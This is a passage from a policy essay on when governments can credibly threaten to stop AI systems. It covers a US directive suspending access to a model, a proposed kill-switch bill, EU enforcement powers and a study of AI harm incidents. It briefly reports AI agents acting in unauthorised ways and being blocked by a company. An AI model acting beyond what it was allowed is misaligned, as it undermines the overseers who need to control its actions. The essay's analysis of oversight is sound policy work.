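| GPT-5.6, 2026 | General release | Small, since nobody relied on it yet | Agreed but objected | 13 days |
| Cruise, 2023 | Driverless taxis | Small, since a rival kept running | Stopped nationwide | Still in force when the business closed 14 months later |
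| Tesla, 2025 to 2026 | Nothing | Lost sales and taxes, if the DMV had acted | Dropped the name "Autopilot" and sued | None |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Service in Italy | Political criticism and a short fall in some users' output | Blocked Italy, then met most conditions | About four weeks |
| Grok in three Asian countries, 2026 | The chatbot, but not X | Small | Restricted image editing | About one to three weeks |

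In every case where something stopped, the overseer lost fairly little compared with what it would lose by withdrawing an AI system that its hospitals or ministries needed. The largest potential loss was from stopping Tesla's factory, and the overseer set aside that part of the penalty. This fits the theory, but six cases can't establish it. They are also well-known cases, so they leave out companies that gave in before any threat became public.

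### American law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable directive. It sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before release. Chatham House notes reports that lobbying cut this period from 90 days. The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission said that the order bars mandatory licensing. The text quoted by Perez is narrower, and provides only that nothing in the relevant section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence or preclearance. This wording does not remove powers that other laws already give.

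The government apparently relied on a 2018 export control law. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but lawyers disagree about whether the letters can cover an AI model that people use over the internet.

Rozenshtein finds the government's case plausible but uncertain. Export law fits a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, but when somebody uses Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Using software remotely has not traditionally counted as an export, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to change that. The government could argue that particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's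 blog, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

No court decided the question, because Anthropic complied. A lawsuit could have taken months, and the company was about to sell shares. The same power could fail against a developer that is able to wait. Its main advantage for an overseer is speed. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). When fewer people have to agree, fewer can object to what the overseer would lose, so a threat is easier to carry out. The power is also easier to use against a company for bad reasons.

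Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it asks for a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would create part of such a process. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

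Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for lacking a working shutdown mechanism and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. A company that earned $50 million a day from a model could defy the order and still keep $30 million a day after the maximum fine, unless customers left or a court enforced the order in some other way. The fine would deter a small developer more than a large one, although the large one's model is probably more dangerous.

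The bill would settle who may order a stop in an emergency, which would make the order harder to challenge, but it would not make the secretary more willing to give it. The president can dismiss the secretary at will, and the published summaries mention no penalty for failing to act. The bill also leaves another agency to define which companies, models and incidents it covers, which would give developers another chance to lobby for narrow definitions.

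### The European Union's powers

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and finally restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring such measures, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

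This resembles the enforcement pyramid, which has a severe penalty at the top and milder ones below. It also gives the developer a last chance to make an offer, which in bargaining theory limits what the overseer can extract. That limit may not matter much for safety if the developer's commitments are good enough. The commitments would at least be legally binding, unlike most of what Anthropic promised in June.

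The Commission does not appear to have publicly restricted a general-purpose model in its first four months with these powers. That is too short a time to tell whether it would. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission might lose a lot by restricting an American model. European companies would have to do without it while their competitors elsewhere kept it, and the US government might retaliate. Chatham House notes that most countries depend on some part of America's AI industry. With the Fable directive, Washington showed that it could cut Europeans off from a model that European law allowed. Some European lawmakers called this an American "kill switch" and wanted the EU to develop its own AI. If it did, the Commission would lose less by restricting an American model, though restricting a European one might become harder.

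### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's study covers 1,213 incidents of AI harm, not only the famous ones. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents using rules fixed beforehand. In about four out of five incidents, nobody had stopped the system.

Among cases where a stop was possible but absent, those in which AI had spread false information or caused economic or social harm were mostly coded as lacking anyone with the legal or institutional authority to stop it. Cases involving physical injuries or agents, which act with little supervision, more often lacked the technical means. A law like the Kill Switch Act might therefore help most where it combines the power to order a stop with the duty to make one possible.

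The study can't measure how well threats work. A database of harms includes only cases in which something went wrong, so it leaves out developers that fixed a system because they feared a stop, and perhaps also stops that came early enough to prevent all harm. The rarity of stops therefore doesn't show that regulators were too timid to act in four out of five cases.

Perez's survey of forty legal and policy instruments covers the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. A developer can see from it that few overseers have a clear duty or power to intervene. American states mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. Perez describes two stops from mid-2026, neither of which used a law written for AI. One was the Fable directive. In the other, the company Hugging Face used its own defences to detect and shut out OpenAI's agents, and no overseer lost anything by it.

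Perez wants laws to require a working means of stopping an AI agent at each place where somebody could halt it, and to let authorities order emergency stops at data centres or other infrastructure. Supervisors and independent evaluators would also get access to the evidence that a stop depends on. That access could reduce disputes like the one between Anthropic and the government over the jailbreak. Overseers would still be reluctant to order a stop, but an official with solid evidence of danger would find it harder to claim that waiting was reasonable.

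### What "putting on brakes" told developers

In late September 2026, after several companies had reported agents behaving in unauthorised ways, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to Condon, he said this was because the country was leading China by a lot and intended to keep its lead. In the same week, he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers.

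A developer could learn something from this remark about how much the government would lose by stopping a project. Overseers usually gain by seeming to have little to lose, so one that says it has a lot to lose is more believable than one that says it doesn't. The remark suggests that the president would give heavy weight to any ground lost to China, and the officials who could order a stop work for him. A threat to halt an important training run for six months would therefore have been hard to believe that autumn.

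But the statement does not rule out another directive like the one in June, which restricted foreigners' access because officials feared that China and Russia would use the models. A president who cares most about the lead over China may think such an order protects that lead. The government had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days before it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, so developers have reason to distrust its general statements, whether they favour restrictions or oppose them.

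The president may have been speaking more to voters and investors than to AI companies, but developers heard him too. A company deciding whether to delay a risky model could reasonably conclude that the government was more likely to stop it for giving foreigners a dangerous tool than for moving too fast. The company would then have reason to check who its customers are and to warn Washington before a launch, but little reason to slow its research.
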